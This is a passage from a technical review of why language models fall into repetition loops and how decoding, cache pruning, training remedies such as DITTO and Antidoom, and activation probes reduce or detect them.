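Dongjie Xu and colleagues built LoopBench, a benchmark of 500 prompts designed to provoke loops. In the 300 extraction prompts, the model must list the people, places and organisations in a long, noisy text as JSON records. One model listed US government departments and then repeated "U.S. Air Force Academy" endlessly. In the 200 recursive prompts, the model must interpret a story, correct the interpretation, expand it and start again. These prompts already include one or two completed rounds. The table shows the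 share of outputs that looped under greedy decoding, with a limit of 2,500 tokens.

| Model and prompts | Full cache | StreamingLLM | H2O | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, extraction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Llama3.2-1B, extraction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, recursive | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama3.2-1B, recursive | 94.7% | 98.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

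LoopGuard lowered the loop rate by 91 to 99 percentage points compared with the full cache, and average output fell from 2,379–2,498 tokens to 1,326–1,457. H2O had the highest loop rates on the recursive prompts, but they were only about two points above those of StreamingLLM, which ignores attention scores. This is weak evidence that ranking by attention preserves repetition and makes loops worse.

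Timing made a large difference. Constant pruning intervened 12.5 times per output on average and still left 79.8% of outputs looping. A version that relied only on high confidence intervened 7.6 times and left 35.4% looping, while the full method intervened 4.8 times and left 1.3% looping. Most of the full method's interventions came between tokens 800 and 1,300, when loops had usually become established.

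The reported success rates probably overstate how well LoopGuard would work elsewhere. The benchmark identifies loops using the same two text ratios and thresholds that LoopGuard monitors, so LoopGuard acts directly on the measures that determine its score. The recursive prompts also include an instruction to keep going, so a long output is partly the result of the model following that instruction. If these prompts begin with the story, as the paper's description suggests, the 32 protected tokens come from the story, and pruning may delete much of the instruction to repeat.

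Some of the recursive results also don't fit the stated design. With 200 prompts and identical results on every run, every loop rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but 2.7% isn't.

Ending a loop does not guarantee a correct answer. The extraction prompts average 3,853 tokens, so at most about 27% of a typical prompt can remain in the cache after an intervention. Dongjie Xu and colleagues do not report whether the resulting lists were accurate. On a separate question-answering test, LoopGuard had an F1 score of 53.6, compared with 50.5 for the full cache. Answers on that test are usually a few words long, and LoopGuard does not act during the first 64 tokens, so the result is weak evidence that its interventions are harmless. The loop tests leave out sampling and models larger than 1.7 billion parameters. The method is not designed to catch reworded repetition.

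### Whether concentrated attention causes the loop

A copying circuit has to attend to earlier copies, so attention would concentrate on them even if something else had started the loop. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025), the earlier comparison of natural and prompted repetition in Pythia, identified two heads that promoted the repeated text in both conditions. In natural loops, these heads reached their full effect only around the second cycle, which fits the idea that focused copying begins after the loop has started. However, Mahaut and Franzon measured which tokens the heads promoted, not where they attended.

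In a simple model, attention alone can produce repetition. *From Self-Attention to Markov Models* (Ildiz, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that generation by a single attention layer can collapse onto a small set of tokens. Larger models have many more components that could strengthen or counteract this tendency.

LoopGuard's results show that established loops often depend on what is in the cache. They don't show that attention to the copies is the cause, because each intervention also deletes other context and disturbs the model's later computations. A better test would delete the same number of unrepeated entries at the same moments. Constant pruning is the closest available comparison, but it changes both when entries are deleted and which ones. *FOCUS & RePAIR* also broke loops without directly changing attention, by replacing two tokens at the onset.

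Losing access to the rest of the context can also cause loops. Chang and colleagues evicted the cache entries whose value vectors had the widest range of numbers. Qwen3-4B then solved only 14.3% of grade-school maths problems, compared with about 53% when random eviction left the same number of entries. It often kept re-examining the problem without reaching an answer. Liu and colleagues found that small caches could make reasoning models write longer outputs, including circular text that never reached an answer.

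Restoring the missing context can prevent many of these failures. In *KV-Rescue*, Cheong, Lim and colleagues (2026) limited the cache of a 7-billion-parameter maths model to 64 selected entries and the last 128 tokens. The share of runaway solutions, which included loops and incoherent text, rose from 2.4% to 13.4%, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 52.8%. The model was already sampling eight candidates for each step, but all came from the same incomplete cache.

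Cheong and colleagues then let a smaller model with access to the full text also propose steps, and a third model chose the best candidate. Runaway solutions fell to 2.8% and accuracy recovered to 81.8%. Stopping candidates with very high entropy or very repetitive text cut the runaway rate further, to 0.2%. The smaller model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so its access to the full text probably mattered more than its ability. Pruning the cache to stop one loop may therefore start another if it removes too much of the original problem.

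## How training creates loops and how it can prevent them

Sampling rules, ablation and cache pruning all act on a finished model, but its tendency to loop comes from training. One explanation is that the training text contains repetition. Another is that the model learns the text imperfectly and therefore loops far more than the repetition in that text would explain.

### Repeated text in the training data

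In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) measured repetition as the share of word pairs in a passage that duplicate another pair. They sorted the passages of five datasets by this score, cut each dataset into six parts of equal length and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding, and they amplified the repetition in their training data more than tenfold.

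Repetitive passages may differ from others in ways other than repetition, so Li and colleagues also ran an experiment they call repetition dropout. During training, they found n-grams that occurred more than once in a passage and hid 60% of them from the model's attention. The model still had to predict the repeated words, but often without access to the other copies. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

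| Training method | Repeated pairs, Wikitext-103 | Repeated pairs, legal texts | Repeated pairs, web pages | Perplexity, Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 51.7% | 74.0% | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 38.8% | 63.4% | 23.5 |
| Repeated n-grams hidden | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25.2% | 28.3 |
| Human text, for comparison | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% | – |

Repetition dropout removed most of the repetition but made the model worse at predicting real text. A check of 300 repeated word pairs suggests this happened because the model uses earlier copies to predict some of them. About half of the pairs served grammar, and hiding the earlier copy hardly affected the model's predictions of them. About a quarter were tied to the subject of the passage, and hiding the earlier copy noticeably lowered the probability the model gave them. For example, a model predicts a person's name in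 a biography better when it can copy the name from an earlier mention.

The experiment left the corpus unchanged and altered only what the model could learn from it. It therefore links the training data to the network's copying circuits. Ordinary writing is repetitive enough that models learn to copy, and this copying later sustains loops.

Training data also seems to explain part of the improvement in later chat models. Llama-2-7B repeated 48% of its word pairs before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on instructions and answers with little repetition lowered this to 15%, while fine-tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which had nearly twice as much repetition, raised it to 54%. Repetition also fell with model size in the OPT family, sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and much more slowly after that.

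### Words that many others lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame particular words. They analysed a simplified generator, a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the current one. The inflow of a word w is the total probability of reaching it from every possible previous word v:

inflow(w) = Σ p(w | v).

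A generator easily returns to a word with high inflow, and from there it can retrace its earlier path. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues merge such a word with the word before it into a single vocabulary item.

A Markov model's predictions don't depend on earlier copies of a sentence, so the sentence would be no more likely after fifty copies than after one. Xu and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the positive feedback seen in real models. High inflow might help a loop start, but it cannot explain why the loop strengthens.

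When Li and colleagues merged all high-inflow pairs, which affected 31% of the training words, the share of repeated pairs in the output fell from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the pairs that recurred within a passage affected 8% of the words and lowered the share to 43.6%. Merging the same number of high-inflow pairs at random raised it to 52.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing repetition.

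They also argue that other successful training methods work by penalising repetition in the data, but their evidence for this is weaker. ScaleGrad, a method that trains a model to favour words new to the passage, cut repeated pairs to 12.5%. A version that acted only on repeated words reached 17.5%. One that acted on an equally large random selection of words reached 23.0%, which kept about 70% of the improvement.

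### What a comparison of finished models can settle

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, used 17 publicly available models to test whether similar-sized models trained on the same text loop alike, as they should if corpus and model size determine looping. In this test, each model is given only the last two tokens and always picks the most likely next one. A fixed point is a token that the model reaches and then repeats forever, and φ is the share of 96 random starting token pairs that lead to one.

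Models trained on the same dataset, the Pile, differed greatly in φ. Pythia-160M scored 0.43, while GPT-Neo-125M, also a transformer, scored 0.05. Every Pythia model from 70 million to 1 billion parameters scored at least 0.36, and every GPT-Neo model from 125 million to 2.7 billion scored at most 0.05.

The two families often arrived at the same token, the line break. It was the endpoint for 59% of starts in the largest GPT-Neo model. That model usually moved on from it, whereas the Pythia models stayed. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus determines where the text goes, and something in the trained network determines whether it stays. The endpoints also had high inflow, but common words generally do. Compared with the 50 words closest to it in frequency, the endpoint stood out for its inflow in only one of 13 models.

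An observational comparison like this can refute the claim that corpus and size determine the outcome, because one clear counterexample is enough. It cannot show what caused the difference, because the model families also differ in tokenizer, training schedule and data order. It also does not contradict Li and colleagues, since repetition in the data can cause loops even if other features of training determine how strongly a model responds to it.

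To isolate a cause, researchers have to train the same model twice and change one thing. The closest public example is a second version of Pythia-410M, trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Its φ was 0.43, compared with 0.46 for the original. But the cleaned corpus was smaller and the training equally long, so the second model was trained on much of its text twice, which reintroduced repetition.

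φ is also some distance from ordinary looping. When Vera Zúñiga let the models see 16 tokens instead of two, it fell to zero in four of six models. No one has established how it relates to repetition in longer text.

### Students that loop more than their teachers

Distillation trains a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. It offers a closer comparison because the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's behaviour. Pipis and colleagues ran nine reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They generated 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. The table shows how many responses looped at a temperature of 0.

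| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping declined as the temperature rose. Within each distilled family, smaller models looped more. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher in 4%. A student that reproduced its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as its teacher, so most of the student's loops must come from errors in what it learned.

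Difficult problems made the errors more visible. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each 15-problem exam by the model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. At a temperature of 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hard problems and 13% at the easy ones. The Phi-4 models were the exception, looping more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", a kind of loop that can only start after the model has solved the problem.

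### How a hard step makes an easy one win

Pipis and colleagues propose that a model falls back on an easy, repetitive step when it cannot tell which step would make progress. Their Proposition 3.1 describes an extreme case with n equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct "hard" action. In the training data, the correct action appears with probability 1 − p, and an easy action, the same in every context, appears with probability p. The learner cannot tell the contexts apart, so it must use the same action probabilities in all of them.

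Let q₀ be the learner's probability for the easy action and qᵢ its probability for hard action i. Training minimises the average loss

−p·ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n)·Σ ln qᵢ,

with all the probabilities adding up to one. At the minimum, each probability is proportional to the weight on its logarithm. The weights already add up to one, so

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy action keeps its probability of 0.30, while the remaining 0.70 splits into five shares of 0.14. Greedy decoding then chooses the easy action every time, although the hard one appears in 70% of training cases. With this value of p, three indistinguishable options are enough to cause the reversal. If the easy action is to restate a fact or start over, the model soon faces the same decision and makes the same choice.

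An action here can be a whole step of reasoning, which may be why reasoning models in the Qwen and Phi-4 families loop much more than the corresponding instruction-tuned models. The reasoning models' training examples contain many restatements and fresh starts, so there is always an easy way to return to an earlier step.

To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter model on an artificial maze called a star graph. A start node leads into a central node, and five paths lead out from it. The prompt lists all the connections in scrambled order and gives a goal at the end of one path. Each training example is a walk that moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Almost every move is easy because it has only one way forward, but at the centre the model has to choose among five paths, and it did not learn how to do this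 from training.

Under greedy decoding, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the centre. It reached the goal in 5.5% of the mazes, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. On shorter paths, the same model learned the right choice at the centre and did not loop. When Pipis and colleagues cut it from twelve layers to two and then one, loops returned even on the short paths. The two-layer model returned to the start about 10 times on average, and the one-layer model about 53 times. The maze thus reproduces the effects of both difficulty and model size. These results come from models that the researchers retrained after fixing an error in the original training code.

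### Small errors that keep recurring

Loops also appeared in a version of the maze without a hard choice. The training walk picked one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if it had missed the goal. The ideal probability was therefore 0.2 for every path. The trained model's probabilities were off by only around 0.05, but it tended to favour the same paths each time it returned to the start. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop. The most visited path in each walk received 11.8 visits on average, and the model reached the goal in only 44% of the mazes.

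The model's top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the centre. Self-reinforcement could explain this, since the model had just taken that path, but it doesn't explain why the second choice also stayed the same 60% of the time, because greedy decoding never acts on a second choice. Part of the repetition therefore came from a stable error that the model would have made even without its earlier output. A stable error may also explain part of the repetition in the OpenThinker trace, where the model kept misapplying the test for divisibility by 11.

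Failing on a path can also make a model more likely to choose it again. In another version with ten paths, the training walk took the correct path half the time and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. A student that could not tell the paths apart would start by giving each a probability of 0.1. After trying a wrong path, it could recognise that one and correctly learn its probability of 0.125, while the other nine would share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding would then choose the path that had just failed. Pipis and colleagues suggest that this may explain the loops they observed, in which the most visited path averaged 16.9 visits.

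A very small amount of looping text in the training data can make loops much harder for a model to leave. When one training walk in a thousand went back and forth endlessly, the model learned to predict that repetition would continue. Its probability of returning to the start rose toward 1 as a loop went on, but stayed near 0.3 without those examples. In the version whose training walks never tried a wrong path, the examples raised the average number of returns from 6 to 34 at a temperature of 0.2. This helps reconcile the two explanations, because errors in learning can start a loop and rare repetitive documents can teach the model to continue it.

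Repetition in the context can make even the teacher loop. In the divisibility problem, QwQ-32B corrected the student's mistake in all five attempts when it took over at the first contradiction. When it took over much later, after the student had repeated the same few sums many times, all five of its greedy continuations looped.

### Why temperature leaves answers too long

Temperature can break a loop without correcting the probabilities that cause it. The next table shows the example with p = 0.3 and n = 5 at different temperatures, and compares the learner with one that can identify the correct action.

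| Temperature | Easy action, confused learner | Correct action, confused learner | Correct action, perfect learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |
| Extremely high | 17% | 17% | 50% |

A higher temperature makes the confused learner less likely to choose the easy action, but most of the freed probability goes to the four wrong actions, and the probability of the correct action never exceeds one in six. If every other choice leads back to the same decision, the confused learner takes about seven attempts on average to choose correctly at a temperature of 1, compared with 1.4 for the perfect learner.

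The maze shows the same drawback. Pipis and colleagues added some exploration of wrong paths to the training walks so the model could learn to try different paths. At a temperature of 1, its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal 72% of the time. But in the version with only small recurring errors, raising the temperature increased accuracy to about 99%, and walks averaged 29.6 tokens, compared with 29.9 for the teacher.

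OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved more like the confused learner. On the problem about pairing letters, Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from the point where the student's final loop began and had GPT-5 check them for any of the insights needed to solve it. At a temperature of 0.7, one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained such an insight. At a temperature of 1, the counts were 8 and 32. Across the AIME problems, the OpenThinker models also wrote much longer responses than their teacher, even at temperatures where loops were rare.

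### Unlikelihood training and DITTO

Early training remedies added a direct penalty for repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the best-known one. Standard training raises the probability of the correct next token. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probabilities of a set C of unwanted tokens by adding the loss

−Σ ln(1 − p(c)),

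where the sum runs over every token c in C. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.99 adds 4.6. In the token-level version, C contains every earlier token in the passage except the correct next one. The sequence-level version has the model write a continuation and penalises the tokens in it that belong to repeated n-grams. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) later combined this approach with reinforcement learning.

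Xu and colleagues aimed DITTO at self-reinforcement itself. They took a sentence from the training corpus, repeated it until it filled the context and fine-tuned the model on a mixture of such texts and normal ones. For a token with probability Pₙ in the nth repeat, the loss is

−ln(1 − |Pₙ − λPₙ₋₁|).

The loss is smallest when Pₙ equals λPₙ₋₁. With λ = 0.5, the setting for open-ended text, a token with probability 0.8 in one copy has a target of 0.4 in the next copy and 0.2 in the one after that. The table compares the methods on Wikitext-103 under greedy decoding. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, from 0 to 1.

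| Training method | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 28.3% | 7.4% | 27.0 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

Unlikelihood training at both levels removed the most repetition, but the resulting text often had little to do with the prompt. Human judges preferred DITTO's text in 65% of direct comparisons. When Xu and colleagues placed repeated sentences in the context, each copy still made the next more likely after unlikelihood training, whereas after DITTO the probability of another copy dropped quickly.

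DITTO still left far more repeated phrases than human writing contains, perhaps because its artificial examples repeat only whole sentences. It also did less well in Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-2, reducing repeated four-word sequences only from 32.6% to 28.3%.

### Training on the token that starts a loop

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Antidoom, a more selective method released in July 2026. Antidoom changes the model's preferences only at the position where a loop begins.

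The software first has the model answer difficult mathematics and coding prompts at a low temperature. It then looks for passages that repeat at least four times over at least 60 characters and finds the first token of the first repeat, which is the loop onset. That token becomes the rejected choice, and up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's next-token distribution become the chosen ones. Using many alternatives keeps the training from teaching the model to overuse a single replacement.

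In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, the tokens that most often began a loop were "the", "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But", which together started about a quarter of the loops. Liquid AI explains this much as Pipis and colleagues do, saying that an uncertain model falls back on common words that restart the same line of reasoning. These words are often useful, and suppressing them too strongly harms reasoning, so the software caps each word's share of the training data.

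Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) then trains the model to score the chosen tokens above the rejected one. It is related to direct preference optimization (DPO), but DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, while FTPO trains only on the last token of an unfinished text. FTPO works on logits instead of probabilities, so raising one token's score does not automatically lower all the others. Another loss term keeps the remaining logits close to their original values and lets those of the chosen and rejected tokens move more freely.

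Training stops early, typically when the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in 35% of the examples. Longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. For LFM2.5-2.6B, collecting 20,000 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one to two hours on one GPU.

The share of looping responses from LFM2.5-2.6B fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. In Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores rose for both models, especially at low temperatures. Liquid AI attributes the gains for LFM2.5-2.6B entirely to reduced looping, because the training examples contain no new mathematics or code. This is plausible, but the company did not test for other effects of the training.

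Before Antidoom, looping was still significant at a temperature of 0.67, and LFM2.5-2.6B scored better as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. After it, both models did best at low temperatures and lost accuracy near 1. At least for these models, higher temperatures had helped mostly by reducing loops rather than by encouraging random exploration.

Antidoom acts when self-reinforcement is still weak, but it does not teach the model which step is correct. In the example with p = 0.3 and n = 5, removing the easy action and splitting its probability equally among the five hard actions would raise each one's probability from 0.14 to 0.20. The model would stop looping but still choose correctly only one time in five. Antidoom should therefore help most when the model can already find the answer once it leaves the loop.

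An independent test found a smaller effect. *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora* (jiguack, 2026), a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied the method to Qwen3.5-9B and tested it on 153 mathematics problems that had supplied no training examples. With responses limited to about 32,000 tokens, the share that looped fell from 57.5% to 34.0%, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.9%, and the average response shrank by nearly half. jiguack withdrew the headline result of an earlier evaluation, in which 70 of the 100 problems had also supplied training examples. Two training runs with identical settings differed by six points in accuracy, so small gains from a single run are weak evidence of improvement.

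The project also compared retraining with a repetition penalty of 1.1. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the penalty alone cut loops from 48.4% to 12.4% and raised accuracy from 55.6% to 63.4%. Retraining alone left more loops, between 20% and 27% depending on the recipe, but reached 68.0% accuracy. Using both cut loops to 7.2% and raised accuracy to 69.9%. The accuracy figures don't reflect all of the benefit of retraining. With the longer limit, the original model solved 18 problems correctly but then kept rechecking its work until it ran out of tokens.

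### Reinforcement learning against loops

Reinforcement learning can penalise loops in complete responses that the model writes during training. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (2026) reports the loop rate of a smaller reasoning model after each stage of its training.

| Training stage completed | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| Training on text that includes reasoning | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions | 14.98% |
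| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

Training the model to imitate worked solutions hardly reduced the loops. For preference training, the company generated six responses to each prompt. If any looped, it used a looping one as the rejected example, regardless of its quality score. During reinforcement learning, it rewarded correct answers and, early on, penalized repeated n-grams.

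Reinforcement learning does not remove loops without such an incentive. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a light round of reinforcement learning added, and Pipis and colleagues found about as much looping in both. Liquid AI did not train a version of its own model without the n-gram penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty contributed.

The final rate of 0.36% is lower than Antidoom's 1.4%, but the models and prompts differed. Reinforcement learning keeps generating new responses, so it can catch loops that appear only after the model has changed. Antidoom needs another round of data collection to do this, which is why Liquid AI recommends several rounds. But Antidoom avoids much of the computation needed to generate responses throughout training, as well as the difficulty of balancing a repetition penalty against other rewards.

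Neither method directly teaches the model what it needs to know to choose a hard step over an easy one. Pipis and colleagues suggest finding the points in a teacher's solutions that the student predicts worst and adding short hints there. They have not tested this, but in their maze task, changing the training examples prevented one kind of loop. When they lowered by 0.1 the probability that a training walk revisits a path, the model with small recurring errors stopped repeating paths under greedy decoding and solved every maze.

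## Loops in long chains of reasoning

A model has many chances to fall into a loop during a long chain of reasoning. Duan and colleagues studied the problems that trigger these loops and the internal states that sustain them. They call the behaviour circular reasoning, because the model uses what it has already written as a premise for writing it again.

### Number loops and statement loops

The team first built LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems that is unrelated to the LoopGuard benchmark of the same name. It contains 100 problems of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are arithmetic problems that require hundreds of decimal places, computed by long division, digit-by-digit square roots or Newton's method, which repeatedly refines a guess. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning on a grid, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. GPT-5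 wrote the problems, and the prompts require the model to show every step.

In a statement loop, one or more whole sentences repeat. In a number loop, a block of digits repeats until the copies fill more than 500 tokens. For example, gpt-oss-20B had to calculate 1 ÷ 193 to 250 decimal places. It correctly found that the digits repeat after 192 places, but when it wrote out the result, it got stuck repeating a block of 25 digits.

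The 500-token threshold is based on the assumption that no problem needs more than 500 digits, but one published example requires the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct response would contain 700 zeros and, if each digit is one token, would be counted as a number loop.

The table shows the share of responses that looped at temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0. All these models used a repetition penalty of 1.1.

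| Model | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 31% / 17% / 15% | 61% / 45% / 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 21% / 14% / 11% | 45% / 36% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 distilled into Qwen3, 8B | 16% / 9% / 3% | 7% / 6% / 0.4% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38% / 24% / 18% | 8% / 6% / 2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20% / 28% / 39% | 33% / 13% / 9% |
| Qwen3-8B (base) | 39% / 21% / 20% | 3% / 2% / 0.3% |
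| Qwen2.5-32B (instruction-tuned) | 50% / 25% / 19% | 1% / 0.6% / 0.4% |

At a temperature of 0.6, number loops were common in all the open models, affecting 14% to 25% of responses from base and instruction-tuned models and 9% to 30% from reasoning models. Statement loops affected less than 3% of responses from base and instruction-tuned models, but 4% to 45% from reasoning models.

Six of the closed models could be run with extended reasoning on or off, which allows a closer comparison. With reasoning on, statement loops were more common in all six, although the highest rate was only 4.9%, in MiMo-V2-Flash. Number loops were less common in five of the six. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with either kind of loop appearing in about 5% of responses when reasoning was on. Anthropic and Google have since replaced both models, and many of the open models also have successors, so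 these rates are for systems from 2025 or earlier.

Models loop far more often on LoopBench than on ordinary tests. At a temperature of 0.6, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model looped on 62% of LoopBench problems but only 7% of 2025 AIME problems.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. They point to the distilled Qwen3 model, which had the lowest total loop rate of any open model at temperature 0.6. But the four highest rates of statement loops at that temperature all came from models distilled from the original DeepSeek-R1, which is consistent with the evidence that student models loop partly because of errors in what they learn from their teachers.

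### How an impasse becomes a loop

Statement loops often begin when a model cannot find an acceptable way to finish. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to work out which of 12 people were telling the truth. It found two consistent answers, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. Checking the 12 statements confirms that these are the only valid answers, so the model had solved the puzzle. But it wrote that such a puzzle should have a unique solution and that it must have made a mistake. Each new approach led back to the same two answers, and eventually the model repeated the whole passage, including "I'm at a loss," word for word.

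Another problem has no solution. It asks for a Tower of Hanoi sequence in which two of the 18 disks move only once each, but every disk except the largest has to move at least twice. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model found that even a three-disk version was impossible and wrote that the full problem might be too. It then continued, "But the problem says to move 18 disks". Some loops on this benchmark may therefore depend on a model accepting a faulty problem as valid.

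Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping responses with 50 others and found that words such as "But" and "Wait", which accumulate just before exact repetition, also receive their largest share of attention at that point. They conclude that this attention drives the loop, but the share may be larger simply because the words are more common. If a word appears twice as often, all its occurrences together may receive about twice as much attention even if no single occurrence receives more.

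To study the stage before exact repetition, the team built a reasoning graph whose nodes are their 200 clusters of sentences with similar activations. An arrow connects each sentence's cluster to the next sentence's cluster. The team formed the clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each sentence to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the average of its members.

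Sentences in the same cluster can differ in wording. In one distilled model, cluster 41 contained new guesses that began with "Alternatively, maybe". Cluster 54 contained rejections such as "No valid pairs. Therefore, invalid." Cluster 90 contained fresh starts, including "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." A path through clusters 41, 54, 90, 41, 54, 90 would mean that the model was guessing, rejecting the guess and starting over.

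The periodic path before exact repetition does not prove that reasoning has stalled, because a systematic search could pass through the same nodes while testing a new case each time. The researchers also built each graph from a finished response, so the later repeated sentences helped determine the clusters.

Number loops usually begin without this hesitation. A long decimal expansion often contains real repetition, such as a run of zeros, which soon fills the recent context.

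### Why the loop continues

As entropy collapses at the start of exact repetition, the model's activations also become nearly the same in every cycle. The researchers compared the activations for one token, such as "But" at the start of a paragraph, in successive cycles. Their cosine similarity,

(a · b)/(‖a‖‖b‖),

rose to nearly 1, which means that the activation vectors a and b pointed in almost the same direction. The distance between them also shrank almost to zero. Some similarity is expected when the same token follows the same words, so this result describes the state of an established loop better than it explains how the loop arose.

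Duan and colleagues attribute the loop's persistence to V-shaped attention, in which attention weight is high on the first few tokens, low in the middle of the text and high again on the most recent tokens. The high weights at the start come from attention sinks. In a loop, the most recent tokens are copies of earlier text. With a 40-token cycle, for instance, the latest 128 tokens are all repeated text after four cycles. The model then has little access to the middle of the context, where it may have stated useful facts or tried other approaches.

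The same V shape appears in normal generation, so it cannot start a loop by itself. The researchers did not change the attention pattern to see whether the loop would end, so it is unclear whether the pattern helps cause the loop or results from it. The work on attention locking in the cache leaves the same question open.

The researchers describe established loops as nearly inescapable, but at a temperature of 1.0 statement loops became rare, while number loops remained common. The sampling settings may explain much of the difference. The researchers combined this temperature with a top-p of 0.9, which removes all alternatives to any token with a probability of at least 0.9. The model therefore can't leave a cycle of digits if every digit reaches that threshold. A repeated sentence often starts with a word such as "But" or "Wait", where the model may still consider several continuations.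 If that word has a probability of 0.75 after truncation, the loop has only a 6% chance of surviving ten more cycles, even if every other token is certain. A higher temperature can therefore prevent many statement loops from becoming established.

Arithmetic also gives a model good reason to continue a pattern, since another zero may well be correct after a long run of zeros. In Phi-4-reasoning, number loops became more common as the temperature rose, possibly because more responses avoided an early statement loop and went on to include long strings of digits.

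### Detecting a loop before the text repeats

The probes that De Negri and colleagues trained on activations sometimes detected a loop before its onset. Duan and colleagues applied the same idea to statement loops in reasoning models. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish sentences in loops from normal reasoning. For the average activations hᵢ of sentence i, it computes the score

xᵢ = w · hᵢ + b,

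where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score means that the sentence resembles those in loops. The classifier was 99.8% accurate in both models that the team studied most closely. Looped sentences have such distinctive activations that this is an easy task, and it says little about how well the classifier can predict a loop.

For prediction, the researchers looked for a lasting rise in the score with the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, a standard way to detect a change in a series of measurements. The running total starts at zero and changes with each sentence:

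Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r).

The reference value r is calibrated to the average score in normal responses. A score above r raises the total and a score below r lowers it, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when the total stays above a threshold h for p sentences in a row. To set h, the highest total in a set of normal responses is multiplied by a safety factor between 1 and 2.

Suppose r is −1, the highest normal total is 4, and the safety factor is 1.25, so h is 5. The table covers nine sentences.

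| Sentence | Score x | Change, x − r | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 12.5 |

The high score in sentence 3 does not trigger an alarm. The total first exceeds 5 at sentence 7, so with p = 3 the alarm sounds at sentence 9.

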